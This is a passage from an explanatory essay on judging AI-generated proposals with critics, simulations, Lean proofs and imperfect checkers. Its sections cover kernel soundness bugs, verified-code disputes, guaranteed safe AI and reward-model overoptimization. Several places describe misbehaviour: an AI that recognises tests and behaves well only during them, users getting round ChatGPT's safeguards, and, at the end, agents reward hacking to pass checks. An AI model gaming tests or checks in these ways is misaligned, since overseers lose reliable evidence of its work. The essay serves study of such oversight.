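| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Two of the nine models improved slightly, one stayed the same and six got worse. When the researchers required the agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every kind of task. Agents that ran more simulations succeeded less often, though this may be partly because agents run more simulations when they are stuck.

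Qian and colleagues found that agents often made new plans after each preview without making progress. Agents also tended to simulate a single idea to confirm it, rather than several to compare them. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, a selector who sees a simulation of only the generator's preferred plan has nothing to compare it with, and should ask for simulations of the alternatives too.

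### Simulated people

The success of some proposals depends on how people respond to them. A health department choosing among ten messages about vaccination could ask a language model to answer as thousands of different residents would, then pick the message that persuades the most simulated residents. This would cost much less than a survey, but it would be useful only if the simulated answers matched how real residents would respond.

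Simulated people are often too agreeable. Li, Wang and colleagues describe a comparison of 31 AI simulators with 451 real participants on 165 tasks. Many of the simulators were too polite and forgiving. A company that used them to choose a customer-service agent would probably overestimate every candidate, and would learn little about how each one handles an angry customer.

A simulation can produce realistic answers and still predict the effects of an intervention poorly. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Zonghan Li, 2026) used three language models to simulate the responses of 59,508 participants in an experiment across 62 countries. How closely the simulated answers resembled the real ones was only weakly related to how accurately they predicted the effect of each intervention. Choosing the models, prompts or populations that gave the most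 realistic answers sometimes made the predicted effects less accurate. Two more experiments, with 20,785 participants in 12 and 27 countries, showed the same pattern.

A health department choosing between messages cares about how each one changes the vaccination rate. A simulator might correctly predict that 60% of residents will get vaccinated, and so look realistic, but fail to predict that one message raises the rate by two points and another lowers it by one.

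In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) turned each person's situation in a survey experiment into a prompt, had language models give a rating from 0 to 10, and applied the same analysis to the human and simulated ratings. The models got the direction of several effects right, but the size of the effects varied from model to model. Simulations like these may be enough to reject a message that backfires, but not to choose between two messages that both help.

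Simulated effects also tend to be too large. Researchers often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two groups by how much individuals vary within a group. Suppose a message raises support for a law by 3 points on a 100-point scale. If people's answers typically vary by 30 points, the standardized effect is only 0.1. If simulated people's answers vary by only 6 points, the same 3-point difference gives an effect of 0.5, which looks substantial.

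*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) attributes this lack of variety to the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. The paper compares four leading models with Chiron, a model built to simulate people, on experiments that Chiron had not trained on. The correlation between simulated and real effect sizes was 0.873 for Chiron and 0.540 to 0.703 for the others.

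The leading models correctly identified only 2 to 5 of the comparisons in which real people showed no effect, while Chiron identified 14. But Chiron detected fewer of the real effects, 20 compared with 29 to 31. The same trade-off occurs with critics that report more real bugs but also more false ones. A department that can test a few messages on real people might prefer the simulator that misses fewer real effects, while one that will use the winning message straight away has more reason to choose Chiron.

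### Operators who choose among simulated plans

Power companies already show grid operators the simulated consequences of their options. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has a system that recommends ways of switching lines to relieve overloads later the same day or the next day. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool* that operators need this help because switching costs almost nothing but there are far too many combinations for anyone to examine.

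*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a high-voltage grid. The tool gives the operator evidence for and against several options, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this to make better use of the operator's expertise and to discourage both blind trust and blanket rejection.

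*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple plans from the tool could reduce the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%. At that time, the tool covered only eight substations and was too slow for anything but planning the next day. The percentage measures how good the plans are, not whether operators choose better plans with the tool than without it.

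A related study, *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026), produces a set of plans for a full day. It scores each plan on four objectives, including how much switching it needs and how much margin it leaves if a piece of equipment fails. It keeps a plan unless another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If one plan brings the highest load down to 97% with two switch operations and another brings it down to 92% with nine, the operator sees both. A plan that needs five operations to reach 97% is removed if it is no better than the first on the other objectives.

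That makes the list of plans short enough to read, but the operator never sees the excluded plans. The plan with five operations might have been the best on something the four scores don't measure. By the study's own account, its objectives don't cover every aspect of how a grid performs, and the method was tested on a single, very congested day.

Slow computation no longer has to prevent operators from simulating a proposal before choosing it. In 2022, the assistant in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* could suggest switching actions in under a second, check whether the grid would survive the loss of one component after each action, and leave the final choice to the operator.

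Getting people to use such tools has been harder, at least in air traffic control. Researchers there have developed displays that show a controller every route an aircraft could take without coming too close to another. *Solution space path planning* (2026) notes that in studies such displays have helped people make decisions, but that only a few of the many decision-support tools for controllers have reached everyday use, because of limited acceptance among controllers.

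A controller or grid operator who rejects a plan may be overly cautious, or may know about a problem that the simulation leaves out. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems by showing operators proposed grid layouts and asking, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They then turned the answers into rules that the planning software has to follow.

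## Machine-checked proofs and the statements they prove

Testing the corrected bill function on every bill up to $1,000 does not show how it splits a bill of $1,000.01. A short argument covers every bill. The function divides the total by the number of people, rounds down to the cent, and charges one extra cent to as many people as there are leftover cents. The shares therefore add up to the number of people times the rounded share, plus the leftover cents, which is the original total.

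Anyone can check this argument in a minute. But AI systems now produce arguments that run to hundreds of pages, and one wrong step can make the conclusion false. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks an argument one step at a time. Hales (2026) names seven proof assistants in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* and focuses on Lean, the most popular among mathematicians.

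### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, the bill function and a claim about it could look like this:

```lean
def shares (total people : Nat) : List Nat :=
  List.replicate (total % people) (total / people + 1) ++
  List.replicate (people - total % people) (total / people)

theorem shares_add_up (total people : Nat) :
    (shares total people).sum = total := by
  sorry
```

The first three lines define the function. `Nat` means a whole number from zero up, `/` divides and rounds down, `%` gives the remainder, and `List.replicate` repeats a number in a list. The next two lines are the *formal statement* that, for every total and every number of people, the shares add up to the total. The proof belongs after `by`. `sorry` is a placeholder that closes any goal (Abramov, 2025, *The Math Is Haunted*), so this file has a statement but no proof yet.

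A person or an AI system has to replace `sorry` with instructions for building a proof. Lean expands these instructions into elementary steps, each applying one of its basic rules. A small program inside Lean, the *kernel*, then checks every step. The software that expands the instructions is large and may have bugs, but Lean accepts a faulty step only if the kernel fails to catch it.

Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can take years. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough for a checker. A selector who trusts the checker doesn't have to read the proof, however long it is. New proofs can also cite old ones. According to Hales, Lean's main mathematical library, mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

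Until recently, people had to turn ordinary proofs into formal ones by hand. For the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal balls, this took about 20 years of human work. AI systems can now do most of this work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that its AI had written in 11 days. So a selector can reasonably ask a generator for a formal proof along with each paper.

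### What the selector still has to read

The kernel establishes that a statement follows from Lean's rules, but the claim about the bill function shows that a proved statement can differ from the one the selector wanted.

The claim is true for every bill, including a bill for zero people. Lean defines division by zero as zero and leaves the whole total as the remainder. For 1,000 cents and no people, the function therefore returns 1,000 shares of one cent each, which add up to the total. The statement requires neither one share per person nor an even split, so a function that charged the first person everything could also satisfy it. Both conditions are easy to add once someone notices they are missing.

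The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a more famous example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers. Buzzard's version in Lean amounts to this:

$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers ℕ include zero. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero and *n* is 3, the two sides are equal. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well-formed.

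Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover that mistake, because no proof exists. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose someone adds a condition to exclude zero, but types *a* < 0 instead of *a* > 0. No natural number meets that condition, so the statement is trivially true. The kernel accepts a one-line proof, and the file still has "Fermat's Last Theorem" at the top.

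### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The papers included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" that stunned leading mathematicians, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with Lean code.

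OpenAI later withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that formal proofs prevent such errors. If 55% of the papers have no code, three picked at random will all lack it about 17% of the time, and these three had the same problem, so they aren't independent cases. The way Lean's kernel works is a better reason to trust the papers with code.

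That reason applies only to what the code proves. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in the release that come with Lean code, and for around 38 of them (13%), the code does not include the statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formal proofs were complete.

For example, paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive, and not the conjecture itself. A selector who saw only "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily assume that the check covered the whole result. Reading the paper may not help much, because in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) report that many of the release's papers differ from their Lean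 code in subtle or significant ways, and that most of the papers are impenetrable.

Buzzard asks four questions about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI:

1. **Does the formal statement match the claim in the paper?** This means reading the statement and the definitions behind it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He runs such code in isolation because it could in theory delete his files.
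3. **Does the code prove the theorem as stated?** It might still contain `sorry`, or add an *axiom*, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof.
4. **Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel?**

In November, Buzzard wrote that for many of the OpenAI papers, nobody had yet answered all four questions, though he had no reason to expect any of the papers to fail.

The official Lean Language Reference gives similar advice in *Validating a Lean Proof*. It distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be built to mislead, and it counts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. For these it recommends a tool called comparator, which compares the theorem in the submitted code with a separate copy of the statement that the selector trusts.

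A small audit suggests that the first question deserves the most attention. The AI-written website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and AI agents repaired them. Six kernels then accepted all 26. But thirteen statements on the site's pages had been stronger than what the files proved, and the agents listed twenty more possible mismatches. In most of these, the file proved something exact about its own definition, while the page was about the real thing that the definition was meant to represent.

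### When the definitions run to thousands of lines

Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line because mathlib already defines whole numbers and powers. Human experts have checked those definitions. Other theorems depend on definitions that mathlib lacks.

The classification of finite simple groups is an extreme case. A *group* is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them as several infinite families plus 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the theorem.

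The theorem's statement is five lines long, but its file imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on. An error in one of these definitions would change the statement's meaning without changing its five lines. People review changes to Tau Ceti's roadmap, but its developers do not aim to curate the library as carefully as mathlib.

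Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definition meant for one sporadic group described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it.

However, this reasoning doesn't catch every mistake. If a definition is too loose and lets in groups that don't belong, every finite simple group is still on the list, and the proof may even be easier, so only someone who reads the definitions would find the mistake.

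Some formal statements have no proof yet, so even this evidence is missing. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of mathlib.

### The kernel bugs of July 2026

A *soundness bug* is an error in a proof checker that lets it accept a false statement. One such bug can be enough to "prove" anything, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

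Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs within a week, releasing the first fix on July 22, 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first bug with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). That bug did not affect anyone who checked proofs with comparator.

The second bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Mathematicians have long believed this conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently.

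On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour, according to a postmortem by Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released the fix the same day and warned that the bug could get past comparator too (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026).

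The disproof had relied on two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in Nanoda that had been fixed a week earlier. De Moura concludes that an independent checker is still worth using, because a false proof would then have to exploit a separate bug in each program, but that users must keep both up to date. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because part of it is a port of the kernel's code. A second checker therefore adds more protection if it is written from scratch.

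The Collatz conjecture is so well known that a disproof was certain to attract scrutiny. A false lemma in an obscure paper might have gone unnoticed for much longer. However, Lean's usual front end would have caught the faulty step, so the bug gives no reason to doubt ordinary proofs that people wrote in good faith.

Lean's developers promised more testing and more independent checkers. According to Artificial Wasteland, by November Lean came with four independently written kernels besides its own, and one command could run a project through all of them. One of the four has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction, although anyone relying on that proof still has to trust whatever checked it.

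### Credit, understanding and reuse

A correct proof of the right statement can still have flaws that no proof checker detects, such as a failure to credit earlier work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from its Astra model. According to experts Howlett interviewed for *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation.

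One of these results improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with a thousand or more dimensions. Steven Miller says its central argument came from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and he considers this misconduct. The other result combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, but OpenAI had announced that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, a claim it later corrected. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who works on the second topic, thinks OpenAI's mathematicians tried to give proper credit in the paper itself, and he blames the publicity.

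The dispute over credit was even more heated for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September, OpenAI announced solutions that break down in finite time, along with a Lean proof. Avigad and colleagues have little doubt that the result is correct, though they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. But Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*, reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of producing a rival proof after learning about his project, an accusation the Lean proof can't help settle.

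A proof can also be correct but useless to anyone who wants to build on it. Earlier in 2026, the company Math Inc. used AI to write a formal proof about the densest packing of balls in eight dimensions while another team was already working on one. Avigad and colleagues write that cleaning up the AI's code was more trouble than it was worth, so the original team discarded it and wrote its own, still with a lot of help from AI. The maintainers in METR's study similarly complained about code that passed its tests but was poorly written.

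### What a proof about a program covers

For a program, the statement to prove is its *specification*, a precise description of what the program should do. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) gives the example of a compression program that an AI system converted from C to Lean and then proved correct. The theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns exactly the original, at every compression level and for all data smaller than about one gigabyte, which is too many possible files to test one by one.

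However, a program that copied its input both times would satisfy the same theorem without compressing anything. The verified program also passed a test suite, which is separate evidence that it does its job.

A proof also rests on assumptions about everything the program depends on. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, bumbledraven (2026) shared an article about two bugs involving a program with Lean proofs. A commenter there points out that the proofs covered neither bug. One let an attacker stop the program from working, a case the specification had left out. The other was in Lean's runtime, the code that Lean programs need to run.

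A verified program could have leaked data the same way ChatGPT did in March 2023. Someone could have proved that the account page shows only what the data store returns for the current customer, assuming that each connection returns the response to the latest request. The proof would have been valid, but the leak would still have happened because that assumption was false.

### The dispute over verified cryptography

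In February 2026, Cryspen and Symbolic Software argued publicly about what "verified" should mean. Cryspen makes libcrux, a library of encryption code with machine-checked proofs, and Symbolic Software sells security services. On February 5, Symbolic Software (2026) published a list of vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries and contrasted them with Cryspen's claim that libcrux offers "the highest level of assurance". One flaw made a counter return to zero after reaching its limit, so the program could reuse a number that must never repeat. With some encryption methods, an attacker could then forge messages.

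Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He argued that the guarantees cover only the verified modules and that Cryspen documents which modules those are. Users still have to trust the compiler, the system libraries and the verification tools, and unverified code needs the usual testing and review.

Bhargavan's main evidence came from HACL*, an earlier library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years of use, the team twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified connecting code, which is only 1,800 lines. He wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, and invited people to look for one.

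The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) described three errors. Two were in the specification for ML-KEM, a standard way for two computers to agree on a secret key. One of these was a rounding mistake. A program can round a fraction to the nearest whole number by adding half the denominator to the numerator, dividing, and rounding down. With a denominator of 16, it should add 8. But the specification always added 1,664, which is right for a neighbouring formula that divides by 3,329, so it turned an input of 0 into 104 instead of 0.

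The program itself used the right number, so it did not match its specification. An attempt to prove that they matched would have failed and exposed the mistake. But nobody had completed that proof, because the build settings made the checker accept the module without one, much as `sorry` does in Lean. A status page still listed the module as verified.

The third error was a false lemma that numbers ranging from 0 to 4,095 are always 0 or 1. It too survived because the checker skipped it by default. Bhargavan had written that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated process that ran the skipped proofs.

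These three errors did not make the program behave wrongly, so Bhargavan's claim about the verified code still held in a narrow sense. But a customer who took "verified" to mean that a computer had checked the module against the published standard would have been wrong. Asking Buzzard's questions about Lean code would have exposed the problem here too, since they cover both whether the specification is right and whether the checker really checked the proof.

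*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's fuller account, lists thirteen vulnerabilities. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, but the two companies differed considerably in how clearly they documented what their proofs cover and in whether they ran the proofs automatically.

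Symbolic Software also complained that Cryspen had blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes. It acknowledges that Cryspen fixed two further problems in March and credited the person who found them. The security policy in Cryspen's *libcrux 0.0.3* now promises advisories for releases that fix bugs. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* quotes Bhargavan's admission to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

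### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from programs to the actions of AI systems. A program's specification can describe its inputs and outputs, but whether a plan is safe depends on what happens after someone carries it out. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose *guaranteed safe AI*, which combines three components:

- **A world model** describes what would happen in the world after each action. People can write it by hand, or a computer can learn it from data.
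- **A safety specification** defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the AI system satisfies the specification within the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose a grid operator has a plan for relieving an overloaded power line. A simulation shows what happens if tomorrow's demand matches the forecast. A verifier could try to prove that no line overloads at any demand within 5% of the forecast. The world model would be the equations for how current divides among the lines, and the specification would be the safe load of each line.

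Dalrymple and colleagues rank different versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Less ambitious version | More ambitious version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Human judges' intuitions | A complete account of everything people might want |
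| Verifier | A few improvised tests | A proof that failure is impossible within the world model |

Their case for this approach starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers also have to assume that the system will face situations in use similar to those they tested, and an AI that recognizes tests could behave well only during them.

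The main objection is that the world model and the specification are the hard part. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that even with a proof, someone must still show that the world model matches the real world, and that it would be better to work directly on identifying the threats and what could prevent them. The speaker, who maintains a popular property-based testing tool, supports formal verification in general, but he considers modern neural networks far too large for today's verification tools.

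The 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* illustrates the gap with NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain internal faults in the landing software, but their proofs did not cover the atmosphere, the parachute or the hardware. According to the essay, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. If those figures are right, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

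Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and offer three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe within the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

As with any simulation, the guarantee weakens as the plan gets longer. The formula also requires a trustworthy value for ε, which may be hard to get. In the ManiGuard experiments, the simulation predicted how often robots would succeed but not how often they would break safety rules, so its accuracy on success would have been a poor estimate of its accuracy on safety.

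Their second reply is that an AI can carry out dangerous plans reliably only if the world is predictable enough, so accurate models must be possible. But this doesn't mean that people could understand and check such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest proving that a plan is safe for a range of things people might do. A wider range makes the proof more trustworthy, but fewer plans can pass.

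The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps a selector because an expert can challenge an explicit assumption before anyone acts on the plan, although the assumption may still be false.

How much the objection matters depends on the property to be proved. One of the proposal's examples is a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If these are a fixed list of known pathogens, the specification mostly concerns the machine and the sequences it receives, but it would not cover a newly designed virus. A proof that the machine makes nothing harmful to people would cover new viruses, but it would need a model of the human body. According to the 2024 essay, a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

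Dalrymple has also led Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA that develops tools for this approach. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) dropped its plan to invest in specialized AI systems that would use the tools, because general-purpose AI had advanced faster than expected. It decided to broaden the tools instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* now describes a toolkit that would let large groups of AI agents produce formally verified work quickly and at scale.

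The programme originally aimed to demonstrate its guarantees on systems that combine software with physical equipment. In 2026, it shifted its main application focus to cybersecurity to fit its new emphasis on tools, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. World models should be easier to build for cybersecurity, because much of what they must describe is software that people can read.

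## Choosing the best of many proposals with an imperfect checker

A proof checker without bugs never accepts a proof of a false statement. Critics, tests and simulators do let some bad proposals through. If proposals are cheap to generate, a selector can ask for a hundred, run the tool on all of them and keep one that passes. Let *p* now be the share of proposals that are good and *f* the share of bad ones that pass, and assume that every good one passes. The share of passing proposals that are good is then

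$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose the checker passes every good proposal and a fraction *f* = 10% of the bad ones. If 20 of the 100 proposals are good, those 20 pass along with 8 of the 80 bad ones, so 71% of the passing proposals are good. If only one proposal is good, it passes along with about ten bad ones, so only 9% of the passing proposals are good.

The number of proposals does not appear in the formula. Asking for more makes it likelier that something passes, but a passing proposal is no likelier to be good. The table shows this for the harder task, where *p* is 1%, if the selector picks at random among the proposals that pass:

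| Proposals | Chance that at least one passes | Chance that at least one is good | Chance of ending up with a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 68% | 10% | 6% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 39% | 9% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% | 9% |

A batch of 100 proposals probably contains a good one, but the selector can't distinguish it from the ten or so bad ones that also passed the checker.

An *f* of 10% is also optimistic for many tools. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, accepted 45% of the wrong Django changes even at high effort. With an *f* of 45%, only 36% of passing proposals on the easier task would be good.

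The number of passes does carry some information. If *s* is the share of all proposals that pass, then

$$p = \frac{s - f}{1 - f}$$

If *f* is 10% and 28 of 100 proposals pass, about 20% of the batch is good. If only 11 pass, about 1% of the batch is good, and the selector should suspect nearly all 11. This inference works only if the selector has a decent estimate of *f* for that kind of task. Even then, chance alone can easily move the number that pass by three in either direction.

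### Why later passes are worse

Many systems generate proposals one at a time and stop at the first that passes. Suppose a selector does this for 100 tasks. On 50 easy tasks, 80% of proposals are good, and on 50 hard ones, 1% are. The tool again passes 10% of bad proposals. Of the proposals that pass on the first attempt, 13% are bad. This rises to 38% on the second attempt and 70% on the third, even with the same tool, because most easy tasks drop out early and leave mostly hard ones.

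In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on two sets of short programming tasks. They had each model write at least 200 solutions per task on one set and 50 on the other. They used the ordinary tests as the checker and a much larger hidden set of tests to determine which solutions were correct.

Weaker models' passing solutions failed the hidden tests more often. This follows from the formula even if *f* is the same for every model, because a weaker model has a lower *p*. For some models, the share of correct solutions among those that passed was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Such a model can't match GPT-4o, however many attempts it gets. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

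The false passes also more often had visible faults, such as ignoring instructions about how to name things in the code. A selector could treat these faults as a weak warning of flaws that the tests missed.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a bad proposal that passes does harm. They gave 1 point for a correct solution, 0 if no solution passed, and a penalty if an incorrect solution passed. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though the score did not penalize computation. With a large enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

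The reason is visible in the 100 tasks above. If a bad proposal costs *c* times as much as a good one is worth, accepting a passing proposal pays on average only when

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

When the loss from accepting a bad proposal equals the gain from accepting a good one, a proposal that passes the check is worth accepting if it is more than 50% likely to be good. First-attempt passes are good 87% of the time and second-attempt passes 62%, so both are worth accepting, but third-attempt passes are good only 30% of the time. If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold rises to 80%, and the selector should stop after one attempt.

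The study's models are old, and results varied even among them. For some, false passes became more common only slowly, which made many more attempts worthwhile. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the model. A selector who uses the same tests with a much better generator starts from a higher *p*, but will also tend to give that generator harder tasks.

### Tools that reject good proposals too

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) extends the analysis to tools that also reject some good proposals. If *τ* is the share of good proposals that pass, the chance of ending up with a good one after *n* attempts at a task is

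$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)} \times \left[1 - \bigl(1 - \tau p - f(1-p)\bigr)^n\right]$$

The second factor is the chance that anything passes, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. The product therefore approaches the first factor but never exceeds it. The paper also shows that the loss from false passes, compared with a tool that passes nothing bad, is at most *n* times *f*. For ten attempts, the limit is one percentage point if *f* is 0.1%. If *f* is 10%, the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

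When proposals are easy to generate, more attempts can replace good ones that the tool wrongly rejects, but they can't remove bad ones that it passes. Suppose a stricter tool rejects half of the good proposals but passes only 1% of the bad ones. On the task where 1% of proposals are good, 34% of the proposals it passes are good, compared with 9% for the original tool. However, the selector needs about 200 proposals, instead of 26, for a 95% chance that at least one passes.

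### When the tool gives a score

Other tools score proposals instead of passing or failing them. The selector generates *n* proposals and takes the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n*. If the score comes from a model that learned to imitate human ratings, raising *n* far enough can make the chosen proposal worse.

To measure this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed the true quality of many answers, but human ratings would have cost too much. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its score the "gold" score. They then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 comparisons the large one had labelled, used a small model to pick the best of *n* answers, and looked up the gold score of the answer it picked.

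The gold score first rose with *n* and then fell. It followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here *R* is the average gold score of the chosen answer, on a scale where a randomly picked answer averages zero and one unit is a standard deviation. The distance *d* measures how far the chosen answers differ from randomly picked ones. The expression under the root, which uses the natural logarithm, is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant *α* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *β* sets how strongly further selection lowers it. Both constants depend on the size of the scoring model and how much data it was trained on.

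Quality peaks where *d* equals *α*/2*β*. With invented values of 1 for *α* and 0.25 for *β*, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Gold score of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The small model's own score kept rising throughout, so anyone watching only that score would see steady improvement. Gao and colleagues developed the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

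The decline is slow because *d* grows very slowly with *n*. In this example, ten answers is still well short of the peak, and going from 150 answers to 60,000 loses about a third of the gain. Training a generator to achieve a high score can increase *d* much further than choosing among its answers.

Random error in the score explains only part of this. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both follow a bell curve, and they vary equally. Then, on average, half of a top-scoring answer's apparent advantage is luck, but a higher score still means better quality on average. For quality to fall, something else has to go wrong at the extremes. For example, a scoring model might learn that detailed plans tend to be better. That could be true of ordinary plans, even if the most detailed of 60,000 plans is mostly padding.

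Larger scoring models and more training data improved results and reduced the decline. Scoring models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection than a smaller one, and its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

The "gold" score came from a model, so the experiment doesn't show where the peak would be with human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a generator directly on people's preferences, without a separate scoring model, using GPT-4 to judge quality. According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), most studies of best-of-*n* still assumed an accurate checker.

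### How often agents satisfy the check and not the task

The calculations above treat *f* as a property of the tool, but it also depends on the generator. If an AI agent optimizes for passing the check, its bad proposals will pass more often than those of an agent that makes ordinary mistakes. Researchers call this behavior *reward hacking* or cheating, though neither term implies anything about the model's intent.

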